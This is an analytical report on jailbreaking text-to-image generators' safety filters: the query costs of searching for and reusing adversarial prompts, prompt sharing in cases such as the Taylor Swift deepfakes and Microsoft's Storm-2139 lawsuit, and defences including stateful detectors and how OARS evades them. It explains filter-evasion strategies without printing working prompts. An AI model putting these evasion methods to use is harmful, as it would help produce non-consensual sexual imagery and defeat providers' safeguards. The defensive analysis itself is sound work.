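For ten pictures, Stable Diffusion is the less expensive target because finding a prompt costs less. The two costs are equal at about 34 pictures, and by a hundred DALL·E 2 is less expensive because its prompts never needed a second attempt. For someone who wants many pictures from one prompt, the prompt's reliability therefore matters more than how long it took to find.

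The DALL·E 2 figures may be too low. If SneakyPrompt's average for that model includes failed searches, each working prompt took about 43 queries, and reuse would take 5.29 queries per picture at n = 10. The 100% reuse rate also doesn't measure how well the pictures match the request. An attacker who discards poor pictures needs more attempts, although the service wouldn't flag the extra ones.

### Adding a penalty

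Yang and colleagues don't report how many of SneakyPrompt's queries the filters blocked, so any value of F is an assumption. Suppose that half were flagged, the low end of what Debenedetti and colleagues found for older attacks on classifiers, and that each flag costs as much as ten queries. The costs, still in queries, become:

| Target | New search each time | Reuse, n = 10 | Reuse, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
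| DALL·E 2 | 146.94 | 15.69 | 2.47 |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 57.06 | 11.57 | 6.43 |

The penalty increases the savings from reuse. At n = 10 on DALL·E 2, a new search costs about nine times as much as reuse with the penalty, and seven times as much without it. The result depends on F. If the service had flagged every query except the last, a one-time attack on DALL·E 2 would cost 259.39 and reuse would cost 26.94.

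The penalty also makes unreliable prompts less attractive. On Stable Diffusion, reusing a prompt triggers an average of 0.44 flagged queries per picture, however few queries the original search took. A hundred pictures made this way would trigger about 49 flags, including those from the search, compared with about 476 for a hundred new searches. On DALL·E 2, only the search would trigger flags, about 12 in total.

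A fixed penalty per flag is a simplification. If a service suspended accounts at the seventh flag, the first six would carry no penalty. A single search against Stable Diffusion's filter draws about five flags, so it would usually stay below that limit, while one on DALL·E 2 would usually reach it. So an attacker who wants one picture may face no penalty. The fixed value of k works better as an average for someone who runs many searches.

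### What this comes to in dollars

SpaceXSI's *Key Information*, the October 2026 price list for Grok's programming interface, lists the older Grok image model at $0.02 per picture and the newer one at $0.04 to $0.08. At $0.02, the 24.49 queries of the DALL·E 2 search would cost $0.49. Ten pictures from ten searches would cost $4.90, and ten pictures from one reused prompt would cost $0.69, including the search. These estimates apply the DALL·E 2 query count to Grok's prices, and a search against Grok's own filters could take far more or fewer queries.

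The count includes blocked requests because SpaceXSI still charges for generation when it judges that a request violates its rules. In its Responses API, which developers can also use to generate images, it charges a fee of $0.05 for each violating request caught before generation. If half of the queries incurred that fee on top of the image price, the search would cost $1.10. If the fee replaced the image price, it would cost $0.86.

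OpenAI charges by the token, the unit it uses to measure text and images, according to its *Flagship models* price list. Image output from the GPT Image 2.6 models costs $30 per million tokens at the standard rate. A 1,000-token image would cost three cents, plus a little for the prompt.

At these prices, few attackers would reuse a prompt to save on fees. Losing the account is a bigger concern. If a suspension comes after seven flags and replacing the account costs $7 in money and trouble, each flag costs $1, fifty times the $0.02 price of a picture. The one-time attack from the DALL·E 2 example would then rise to $12.73 per picture, and reuse at n = 10 to $1.29, with flags making up nearly all of each amount.

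### How many pictures one prompt can give

The savings from reuse depend heavily on n, the number of pictures the attacker wants from one prompt while it still works. For many purposes, n is small. A prompt for a cat on a sofa produces more pictures of cats on sofas, which don't help someone who needs a cat driving a bus. A person forging photographs of ten politicians may need ten searches, and n starts again at zero for each one.

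A filter update can also stop a prompt from working. If the cat-free service updates its text filter every 30 days and the attacker wants a picture every three days, n is at most about ten. If they want only one a month, saving the prompt gains them almost nothing. Outsiders don't know when updates will come, so an attacker can't be sure how many pictures they will get from one search.

The attacker also has to discover that the prompt has stopped working, which takes more queries if the prompt was already unreliable. With a reuse rate of 69%, about three attempts in ten fail anyway, so the attacker might wait for three refusals in a row before giving up. At a penalty of ten queries per flag, those three refusals count as 33 queries, including the three attempts themselves. Spread over ten pictures, they raise the average for reuse on Stable Diffusion from 11.57 to about 14.9 queries per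 picture.

A ban affects the account rather than the prompt. An attacker who can open another account can send the same prompt again, and the ban counts as part of k. If the provider requires verified identities and the attacker can't get another account, n stops increasing and they can't search for a replacement prompt.

### When a new search is just as cheap

Once an attacker has a working prompt, the cost of finding it is already spent. For the next picture, they only have to compare the cost of resubmitting it with the cost of a new search. Resubmitting is cheaper if

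r > (c + k) / (Qc + Fk + k)

With no penalty, this is simply r > 1/Q. If a new search takes about ten queries, a saved prompt is worth sending as long as it works more than one time in ten. With half the search queries flagged, the minimum reuse rates are:

| Target | No penalty | Flag costs 10 queries | Flag costs far more than a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 4.1% | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 10.5% | 16.4% | 17.4% |

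SneakyPrompt's measured reuse rates are well above these minimums. The lowest rates for DALL·E 3 are the 5% to 9% that Wen and colleagues report for the attack DACA. At those rates, a new search could be cheaper than reusing a prompt.

Reuse can also lose its advantage when a new search takes few queries. The SneakyPrompt variant that scores candidates on the attacker's own computer needed only 2.18 queries against Stable Diffusion's filter, and its prompts passed again 55.25% of the time. Resubmitting one therefore takes 1/0.5525 = 1.81 queries on average. Counting the first search, reuse takes fewer queries per picture only from the sixth picture onwards, and even at n = 10 it takes 2.03 queries against 2.18. An attacker with few queries but plenty of computing power could just as well search again, and would get a picture closer to what they wanted each time.

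Counting labour can make reuse the better choice again. In Mustafa and colleagues' tests, rewording by hand produced restricted pictures in about half to three-quarters of attempts, so a new prompt took no more than about two tries on average. At that rate, reuse saves hardly any queries, but it does save the writer from having to think of another wording.

### Prompts built without queries

In a zero-query attack, the attacker builds the prompt without querying the generator, so they risk being flagged only when they send the finished prompt. Debenedetti and colleagues describe comparable attacks on classifiers as perfectly stealthy but limited in how often they succeed.

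Let L be the cost of building one prompt locally, s the chance that it works when first sent, and b the chance that the service blocks it. An attacker who builds a new prompt after every failure then pays, on average,

cost per picture = (L + c + bk) / s

In Li and colleagues' small test on gpt-image-2, about 7% of FGD-Jail's prompts returned no picture and 22.2% produced an unsafe one on the first try. Each success therefore took an average of 4.5 prompts, each sent once, and about 0.3 of those queries were flagged, if every missing picture was a block. Counting each flag as ten extra queries, the online part comes to about 7.7 queries per success, compared with 147 for SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 2. The services and the definitions of success differ, so the size of the gap means little. A zero-query attack probably avoids most of the risk to the account, but it requires local computing and produces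 many useless pictures.

An attacker could try to raise s by training a surrogate on the target's decisions. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this requires sending the target many examples, including some that it flags, so the attacker is exposed again before the attack begins.

Reuse saves few queries here because there was no online search to avoid. DACA is another zero-query attack. Deng and Chen report that on DALL·E 3, about 64% of its new prompts and 91% of selected saved ones pass, which means an average of 1.56 queries per pass for a new prompt and 1.10 for a saved one. An attacker who kept the prompt would mainly save the computing needed to write the next one.

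## What happens when working prompts are shared?

Reusing a prompt saves more effort the more pictures it produces, and the person who found it doesn't have to make them all. When someone posts a working prompt on a forum, readers can use it without doing the search themselves. Only the finder needs skill, patience or software for the search, and only the finder's account is at risk while it runs.

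Suppose that a finder posts a prompt for the cat-free service. If U readers each send it a times, and each attempt succeeds with probability r, the expected output is

pictures = U × a × r

With 200 readers, five attempts each and a reuse rate of 70%, one search leads to 700 cat pictures. Sharing also spreads the 300 refusals across the readers' accounts, an average of 1.5 per account. One person who sent all 1,000 requests would receive every refusal. If each refusal counted as a flag and the service suspended accounts at the seventh, that person would go through more than 40 accounts.

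Sharing a prompt also exposes it to the provider, which can read the same forum and block the prompt for all 200 readers with one filter update. The prompt may also work less well for readers whose app or settings differ from the finder's.

Sharing a prompt increases the number of victims only if readers can change who appears in the picture. If 200 readers use a prompt that produces one neighbour's cat, they get more pictures of the same cat. They could get pictures of 200 different cats if the prompt still works after each reader swaps in another. Yang's, Wen's and Deng's groups measured reuse rates for unchanged prompts, so their results don't show how often an edited prompt would pass.

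A one-time attacker who wants a particular image, such as a politician in handcuffs, gains nothing from sharing the prompt. They can still do a lot of harm, because anyone can copy the image without using the generator. The number of people who see an image is therefore a poor measure of how many used the prompt.

### The Taylor Swift images

In January 2024, sexual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. CBS News reported that Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, had traced them to the anonymous message board 4chan. Users there had made a game of getting commercial generators to produce lewd or violent pictures of famous women. In one thread, posters encouraged others to get past the safeguards of DALL·E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator.

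The participants shared wording and, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*, competed daily for weeks to find words and phrases that would pass the filters. A press report copied into the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, adds that users were asked in the thread to post their tips for the others. The contest encouraged people to search for new wordings and the posted tips made reuse easy, so the same person could do both at different times.

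The images left these groups quickly. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* describes a repeated pattern in which people organise and create abusive material on Telegram, then distribute it on X. The Swift images had more than 45 million views on X before their removal, according to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer* page. We can't tell from that figure whether one person made all the images or many people each used a shared prompt.

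Microsoft added protections to Designer after 404 Media linked the images to 4chan and to a Telegram channel whose members used the tool, according to the outlet's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* reports OpenAI's statement that its own safeguards blocked requests for public figures by name.

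This is the clearest public case of people sharing ways around commercial filters, but the evidence linking the best-known pictures to a particular service is weaker. Researchers quoted by NewsNation were 90% confident that diffusion models had made the images, but did not try to identify which ones. 404 Media's evidence indicates that the group that spread the pictures used Designer, but it doesn't show which pictures came from Designer or how many came from a prompt that somebody else had found.

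### Resold access to Microsoft's image service

A finder can also share software and accounts, which save the user even more work than a prompt does. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who developed the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. Providers often sold access at different levels of service and price. Buyers also got detailed instructions for making forbidden pictures, including sexual images of celebrities.

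Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants stole API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, from several of the company's customers. Their software then sent image requests to Microsoft's hosted version of DALL·E as if those customers had made them. Microsoft says the defendants designed a simple interface so that less skilled people could use the stolen keys without writing code.

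When an attacker uses a stolen account for either a one-time or a reuse attack, the provider bills the legitimate customer for the pictures and directs any warning or suspension to that customer. Until the key stops working, the attacker has little reason to limit queries. A buyer who reuses a prompt still doesn't need the skill to find one, which was presumably part of the instructions' purpose.

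According to the complaint, the software also reported when the service had rejected a prompt under its content policy, and tried to stop the service from rewriting prompts. An intermediate server logged the prompts and the filtering results. Microsoft alleges that these features, along with the stolen access, let the defendants find ways around its safeguards. Whoever ran the server could in principle have learned from every customer's attempts, so users of such a network may unknowingly help find workarounds. Microsoft doesn't allege that the operators used the logs this way.

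#### The documented scale

Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images. According to the complaint, four of the seven end users it describes made sexual images of celebrities without consent, while the other three gained unlawful access but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Counting everyone with access would therefore overstate how many people made forbidden images.

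An anonymous emailer told Microsoft's lawyers of a much larger number, claiming that one of the network's servers had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published a screenshot of the email to show how members had begun to blame each other after the lawsuit, and did not endorse the figure. Even if it is right, many of those users may never have made an image.

The harm went beyond the people in the pictures. NCSL, an association of US state legislatures, published slides about the case that list the targets as women, minority groups, celebrities, children and the customers whose keys were stolen.

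#### Microsoft's response

Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024, about five months before it sued. The court then let Microsoft seize a website that the network relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators in the United States and elsewhere.

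The complaint contains allegations, not a court's findings. Microsoft sensibly kept the prompts out of its filings to avoid spreading them, so outsiders can't tell whether a few prompts produced most of the images or users mostly wrote their own. The case is good evidence that some people build and sell what others use, but weaker evidence about the reuse of individual prompts.

### Grok and the pictures that a service permits

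The largest case of 2025 and 2026 seems not to have required anyone to find a working prompt first. After xAI introduced a one-click feature for editing pictures, its chatbot Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December 2025, including about 23,000 of children, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a British non-profit.

MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the Center based the estimate on 20,000 images drawn at random from more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly on X, and classified the sample with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, were sexualised.

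Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so the estimate of 23,000 for children is based on roughly 100 sampled images. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000. For the total of 3 million, the corresponding margin is only about 30,000 either way.

The count depends more on how "sexualised" is defined than on chance. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the Center counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. Some of those people may have asked for the pictures themselves. AI Forensics' figure for people in minimal clothing was lower, at 53%.

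#### Was this filter evasion?

As far as the public evidence shows, most of Grok's sexualized images did not come from adversarial prompts. An adversarial prompt has to get past a filter meant to block the picture, and for most of these 11 days xAI seems to have permitted pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Using the feature took one click. The Daily Aus reports that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, reposted generated pictures of himself and others in bikinis. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports that X limited the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January. Those users could still ask for the same kinds of pictures.

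The images of children probably belong in a different category. xAI is unlikely to have meant to permit them, so its safeguards presumably failed. But safeguards can fail on a plain request that makes no attempt to get around them. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) covers a Grok-generated "apology" that cited a failure in safeguards. A user had prompted Grok to write it, and xAI had not issued it, so it is not evidence of what went wrong.

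After xAI announced its restrictions on 14 January, editing a picture of a real person to put them in revealing clothing broke a stated rule, so a prompt that did this could count as adversarial. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the standalone Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs. If the restriction applied to X but not to the app, those users didn't have to evade anything either.

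Indonesia and Malaysia were the first governments to act, according to The Daily Aus. Particle.news reports that the Center did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised pictures, not of victims or successful attacks. It is still far more than the thousands of images that Microsoft alleges came from a network with its own software, stolen accounts and paying customers. Grok's images were made with a button in less than two weeks.

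### What people share in online communities

Two recent studies measured what people who make sexual fakes of real people share with each other. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed the text of 282,154 posts from one 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 80,366 posts from another 4chan board and identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos in them.

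On the first board, Medeiros and colleagues found that 2.2% of posts mentioned prompts, compared with 3.55% for image models and 4.9% for LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an open model to draw a particular person or style. The 2.2% includes prompts written for open models, which have no filter to evade once a user runs them at home, so prompts that get past a commercial filter must be even rarer.

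Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each image or video. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the open Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, which is also open. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, another open model. Commercial services could account for some of the rest, but the researchers saw users evade the restrictions of general-purpose services "only in a small number of instances".

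Medeiros and colleagues give commercial services a larger role. Grok made up 12.9% of the mentions of models on the board they studied and Stable Diffusion 11.7%, which they take as a sign that "jailbroken" general-purpose models account for a significant part of the activity. These figures are weak evidence for that, because Stable Diffusion is an open model that nobody needs to jailbreak, and a post that mentions Grok may describe a refusal or a picture that Grok made without a jailbreak.

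On these boards, a shared model file mostly does what a shared prompt would do on a commercial service. It also lasts longer, because a provider can block an adversarial prompt for everyone on its service, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of home computers. Cui and colleagues found that one archive hosted nearly all of the sexual models that users shared. Other sites had deleted 63.0% of the archive's models at least once, yet people could still download them.

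#### Asking, learning and paying

Many people on these boards want a finished picture and have no interest in the tools. The two studies disagree sharply on how often they get one:

| | Medeiros and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 165 days in 2025 | 41 days in 2026 |
| Requests for images | 17,702 | 16,876 |
| Share answered | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| What counted as an answer | A reply that shared content | A fake of the same person anywhere in the thread |

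The boards have different customs, and the second study's test is much easier to meet. It can count a celebrity picture that somebody posted for another reason. Both studies also miss some answers, because the first used an imperfect text classifier and the second used face recognition.

Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five fakes. Together they posted 4,981, about a fifth of the total, and the most active posted 780. About 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, so the true share posted by a small group could be higher or lower. Some of the 61 advertised paid commissions on private channels, and 17 gave others technical advice.

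Such advice may lead users to start making fakes. Among the named users in Medeiros and colleagues' study, 71 began posting fakes after taking part in other ways, and 40 of them (56.3%) had previously dealt with someone who taught or shared tools. The researchers see those teachers, who wrote only 1.3% of posts, as a good target for intervention. That is plausible, but the 56.3% needs to be compared with the share among users who never began making fakes. If most of those users had also dealt with a teacher, such contact would explain little about why the others started.

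The people who spread access on Reddit are often customers. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned commercial apps that undress people in photographs, and two-thirds contained a referral link. The apps gave credits to users who recruited others. Mentions of the leading app fell sharply in October 2025, when its operator changed its terms to let it cancel rewards and remove credits. Customers of these apps don't have to get past a filter, because the apps are made to produce such pictures, but the drop suggests that much of the sharing depends on the reward.

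#### Who appears in the pictures

Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the fakes showed people who were not celebrities, and about three-quarters of the requests were for fakes of such people. They contrast this with 4.7% in earlier work and conclude that abuse has moved from famous people to ordinary ones. The comparison is weak because the marketplace behind much of that earlier work allowed only celebrities as targets. The new figures are still strong evidence that ordinary people are now common targets on this board, even though the classifier used to tell them from celebrities was right only 88% of the time.

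A requester who posts a photograph of a classmate is targeting one particular person, much like the one-time attacker. The resulting picture may reach very few people, even though thousands may share the method used to make it. Cui and colleagues found fakes of one celebrity in 38 threads, but fakes of ordinary people rarely left the thread where they first appeared. Counting views, as in the Swift case, would miss most of these victims.

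## Which defences stop the search, and which stop reuse?

Once someone posts a working prompt on a forum, making the search harder no longer helps against that prompt. The provider has to block the prompt or catch the pictures it produces. Catching the pictures is also the main defence against a zero-query attack, because there is no search to detect.

Yang and colleagues suggested four defences in the first version of the SneakyPrompt paper, and Villa and colleagues suggested six after studying DALL·E. Few of the ten have had any test:

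| Defence | Suggested by | What it mainly hinders | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each word separately, not just the whole sentence | Yang and colleagues | Any attack that disguises single words | No |
| Block words that are in no dictionary | Yang and colleagues | Any attack that uses invented words | Yes, in a similar form |
| Train the filter on known adversarial prompts | Yang and colleagues | Reuse | No |
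| Remove forbidden subjects from what the model learns | Yang and colleagues | All attacks | Not by them, but others tested related methods |
| Make refusals take as long as successes | Villa and colleagues | Search | Partly |
| Hide the rewritten prompt | Villa and colleagues | Search | No |
| Translate less common languages before filtering | Villa and colleagues | Any attack that uses those languages | No |
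| Remember refused prompts and refuse them again | Villa and colleagues | Repeated identical requests | No |
| Send the user's browser only what it needs | Villa and colleagues | Search | No |
| Use the same filters for every model | Villa and colleagues | Comparing models to find weak filters | No |

### Giving the searcher less to learn from

The time a refusal takes can show which filter blocked a request. Adding a random delay can hide this for a single request, but an attacker can recover it by repeating the request. Suppose the cat-free service's word list refuses in 0.1 seconds and its image filter in 10, and the service adds a random delay of up to 20 seconds to both. One refusal after 15 seconds could come from either filter. If the attacker sends the same request 20 times, the fastest refusal will take about one second on average if it comes from the word list, and at least 10 seconds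 if it comes from the image filter.

Villa and colleagues suggest delaying refusals to match the timing of successful requests instead. After blocking a request, the service would pick a random time from the range successful requests normally take and hold the refusal until then. To check whether this was feasible, they fitted standard statistical curves to the response times they measured on DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3's programming interface and ChatGPT. They found at most very weak evidence against the fit in all three cases. A provider could therefore generate realistic delays, but the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could still tell the filters apart.

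One timing difference would probably remain, because an image filter can only refuse after the picture exists. If the service picks a delay shorter than the time that has already passed, the refusal comes late. Customers whose harmless requests were refused would also wait longer to find out.

Villa and colleagues propose hiding rewritten prompts by deleting each one from the language model's working text as soon as the image model has used it. A user then couldn't get the language model to reveal the prompt, because it would no longer be in that text. The service could restore it when a customer asks for a variation on the last picture.

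Disguising the timing of a block would hide little from developers who use OpenAI's API, because its error messages can already show whether the block came at the input or the output stage.

Some newer attacks use everything the service returns. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes one that profiles the hidden defences using pictures, refusal texts and the blank images that some services return. The profile covers which subjects the service forbids, how strict it is, and whether it mainly checks text or images. Less detailed refusals would remove some of this information, but a service can't stop returning pictures.

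### Limits and penalties

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. Villa and colleagues sent DALL·E 3 more than 3,000 requests without exceeding the limit for ordinary users. SneakyPrompt stops after at most 60 queries, so a limit tight enough to interrupt it would also frustrate a customer who wants 30 versions of a birthday card.

Penalties for flagged queries help distinguish an attacker's search for a working prompt from ordinary use, because a search usually triggers far more refusals. They make searching harder, but they don't affect someone who reuses a prompt that always passes.

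### Detecting a search from its pattern

A provider can also look at an account's requests together. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, developed this idea for image classifiers, where an attacker typically sends many slightly altered copies of one picture. A long run of near-copies is suspicious even if each one looks harmless.

Their detector stores a user's recent queries as embeddings. For each new query x, it finds the k most similar stored queries, x₁ to x_k, and calculates the average distance to them:

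d(x) = (|E(x) − E(x₁)| + … + |E(x) − E(x_k)|) / k

Here E is a neural network trained to give similar pictures similar embeddings, even after a small rotation or shift. If d(x) falls below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and the service can cancel the account. Chen and colleagues suggest sometimes waiting for a random number of more queries before cancelling it, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the detector. They measure the defence's success by the number of accounts an attacker uses up.

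They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures, sent in random order, would trigger a false alarm, and they acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. At 0.1%, a customer who sends 100 requests has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent.

#### How attackers got around it

The first weakness is that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. A later detector, Blacklight, therefore compares each query with recent queries from all users and rejects close matches instead of banning anyone. Its developers reported that none of the attacks they tried succeeded. Blacklight clears its stored queries daily, and they estimated that if an attacker waited for each clearing, the fastest successful attack would take about three years.

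Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then showed that rejections leak information. Their method, OARS, learns from the detector's responses how similar two queries can be before the detector rejects one, then keeps the attack's queries just different enough to avoid rejection. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses, or whether it has one. Feng and colleagues tested OARS on four detectors, including Blacklight. It raised the best attack's success rate to almost 100% on each, up from close to 0% on the strongest. The attacks still succeeded at a high rate after several changes to the detectors.

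A provider that tightens the detector to catch more attackers may have to accept more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attack queries such a detector can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

A newer detector may have restored some of the lost protection. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS still succeeds against it, but only by adding so much noise that the altered image is of little use. The detector's developers ran this test themselves, and Blacklight also looked secure until someone else attacked it.

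Eykholt and colleagues think researchers set the wrong standard when they expect a defence to withstand an attacker who knows all about it. Ordinary computer security relies on several imperfect defences that slow an intruder down and give staff time to react. They found that simple detection techniques could stop existing attacks on classifiers during the early probing, though they concede that these techniques may not suit every application. Their argument supports installing an imperfect detector, but Feng's results are a good reason not to rely on it alone.

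#### Would it work on an image generator?

Nobody appears to have published a test of such a detector on an image generator. Villa and colleagues suggest looking for consecutive requests that are more alike than an average user's, combined with replies that switch between refusals and successes. They expect SneakyPrompt to show both signs, but they didn't test it.

Searches for prompts may be too short to detect by looking for similar queries. The original detector averaged the distance to 50 earlier queries. SneakyPrompt averaged about 24 queries on DALL·E 2, and some searches take only about two. A detector that needs 50 similar queries would miss nearly all of these searches. One triggered by a single similar query would catch more, but it would also flag almost every ordinary user who revises a prompt.

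Few people have an innocent reason to send a classifier 50 near-copies of one photograph, but customers of an image generator revise their requests all the time. They also reword requests that were wrongly refused, and three or four rewordings in a row look like a short search to a detector.

Even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag harmless accounts if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts are running a search, and the detector flags 90% of them and 1% of the rest. It flags 90 attackers and 999 harmless accounts, so about 92% of the flagged accounts have done nothing wrong. An automatic ban would be hard to defend at that rate, but a provider could temporarily apply stricter filters to the flagged accounts or have a person review them.

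Villa and colleagues warn that a well-funded attacker could easily switch accounts. Comparing requests across all accounts would catch this, but thousands of unrelated users ask an image generator for nearly the same birthday card, so similarity between accounts is weak evidence of an attack.

A shared store also raises privacy problems. Prompts can contain names, illnesses and sexual interests. Chen and colleagues store embeddings partly to avoid keeping full copies of users' pictures, but an embedding still keeps much of a picture's meaning. Villa and colleagues point to earlier research on detectors that leak information between users. For example, if the service rejects your unusual request because it resembles a recent one, you learn that somebody else sent something similar.

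### Blocking prompts that already work

The simplest defence against reuse is a list of known adversarial prompts. A provider can collect them from forums, user reports and its own records, and refuse exact copies. This should cause few wrongful refusals, because hardly anyone would send the same long, odd prompt by chance, but it misses a copy with one word changed.

To catch close variants, a service can compare the embedding e(x) of each new prompt with the embeddings of the known ones, a₁ to a_n, and block x if

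max(cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_n))) > t

where t is a threshold. A lower threshold catches more variants but blocks more harmless prompts. The risk is greater than with a list of plainly forbidden phrases, because an attacker chose each adversarial prompt to resemble something the filter allows. Its nearest neighbours may be perfectly ordinary requests.

Villa and colleagues' cache of refused prompts could limit reuse before anyone reports a prompt. They designed it mainly to stop attackers from measuring response times with identical requests, but it also avoids generating pictures that the service would probably reject. Each entry expires after a while, so a mistaken refusal doesn't become permanent.

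Take the forum prompt for the cat-free service, which works 70% of the time and gave 200 readers 700 pictures. Suppose the cache covers all accounts and includes prompts whose pictures failed the image filter. The prompt then works only until its first refusal, so the expected number of pictures is

r / (1 − r) = 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3

After that, it fails for every reader until the entry expires. This is a large effect for a defence that needs so few resources, although readers could make the prompt work again by changing it slightly. The cache also has no effect on a prompt that always passes, and customers could no longer retry a harmless prompt after an unlucky refusal.

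Training the filter on known adversarial prompts, which Yang and colleagues call adversarial training, may also help it catch variants the provider hasn't seen. They warn that attackers could still find new prompts. After retraining, people who had been reusing prompts would have to search for new ones, and the limits and penalties on searching would apply again.

Using the same filters for every model could make prompts easier to reuse. It removes the weak filter on an old model, but a prompt that gets past the shared text filter on one of the company's models will get past it on all the others.

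### Checking the picture, whatever the prompt

An image filter examines each new picture, so it applies to new prompts, reused prompts and prompts built without any queries. Chen and colleagues say that their detector can't catch zero-query attacks and must be combined with another defence. For an image generator, the other defence has to include a check on the picture, because an attacker can test the wording against public text filters in advance.

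Image filters can limit reuse, since each one in Yang's tests blocked more than a quarter of SneakyPrompt's saved prompts. But a filter only helps with the subjects it covers, so one for sexual content would do little against a reused prompt for an image of a fake arrest.

#### Changing what the model can draw

Some defences change the model or steer it during generation to try to stop it from producing forbidden pictures, so that a filter doesn't have to catch them. Zhang and colleagues tested nine of these defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and none protected well against every kind of forbidden picture. SPEED cut the share of prompts that produced risky pictures of political figures from 91.4% to 20.1%, but for copyrighted cartoon characters the share rose from 82.6% to 85.4%.

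Another method, TRCE, cut the rate for cartoon characters to 15.7%. A third method, MACE, cut it to 28.1% but did more damage to the model in general. On a measure of how well pictures match their prompts, the original model scored 30.97, TRCE 30.40 and MACE 23.91. In some tests the training failed and left the model unusable.

Yang and colleagues argue that SneakyPrompt would also work against an altered model, since it only needs to see what the model returns. In the first version of their paper, they add that people can describe a missing subject in other words. A generator that has never learned the word "cat" may still be able to draw fur, whiskers and tails.

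#### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence often looks strong against attacks its developers already knew, so a better test lets the attacker adjust. In the final version of their paper, Yang and colleagues added a filter that blocks any prompt containing a non-English word, similar to their earlier idea of blocking invented words. They then restricted SneakyPrompt to 10,000 common English words.

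The adapted attack still found a passing prompt every time in five of six set-ups. In the sixth, where the other filter was a text classifier, its one-time rate fell from 78.84% to 73.61%. Yang and colleagues write that searches took 3.11 more queries on average, but the averages in their table imply about 2.6. TextBugger, which often alters the spelling of words, did much worse. When the other filter was Stable Diffusion's own, its one-time rate fell from 100% to 36.38% and its reuse rate from 38.65% to 18.42%.

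The filter stopped much of an older attack but had little effect on an attack adapted to it. It would also block every customer who writes in Spanish, a drawback the paper doesn't measure.

Combining defences seems to help more. *Dynamic Defense Profiling* reports that its attack, which adapts to what it learns about the service, succeeded 88% to 100% of the time against single filters but only 24.21% of the time against combined defences. That is still a high success rate, and an attacker can post any prompt that works for others to try. Extra layers also block more harmless requests, as OpenAI's test of GPT-4o showed.

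*PromptSafe* (2025) describes a defence that scores how harmful a prompt looks and steers the generator more strongly when the score is high. Attackers who could alter the prompt's embedding directly lowered the scores of harmful prompts, which weakened the protection. The defence held up better against attacks that only changed the prompt's wording. That result is more relevant to a commercial service, where outsiders can't change the embedding, but it comes from the defence's own developers.

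### Does secrecy help?

Hiding the scores, thresholds and order of the filters mainly hinders the search, because an attacker needs more queries to find a working prompt. It doesn't stop someone who copies one from a forum.

Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. Villa's group worked out much of DALL·E's design from response times and comparisons between models. Eykholt and colleagues describe a similar history with image classifiers, where many published defences worked by hiding the gradients attackers wanted, and other researchers easily got around them.

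Villa and colleagues criticise providers for relying on secret filters, because outside researchers can't examine them and give useful feedback. They would prefer filters that many companies share and researchers can test openly. Small companies would gain the most, since they could use well-tested filters instead of building their own.

However, a serious drawback of public filters is that an attacker could run an exact copy at home, test prompts on it without risk, and send the service only one that passes. In current zero-query attacks, the attacker has to guess what the hidden filter is like. If every company used the same public filter, a prompt that passed it on one service might also pass on all the others.

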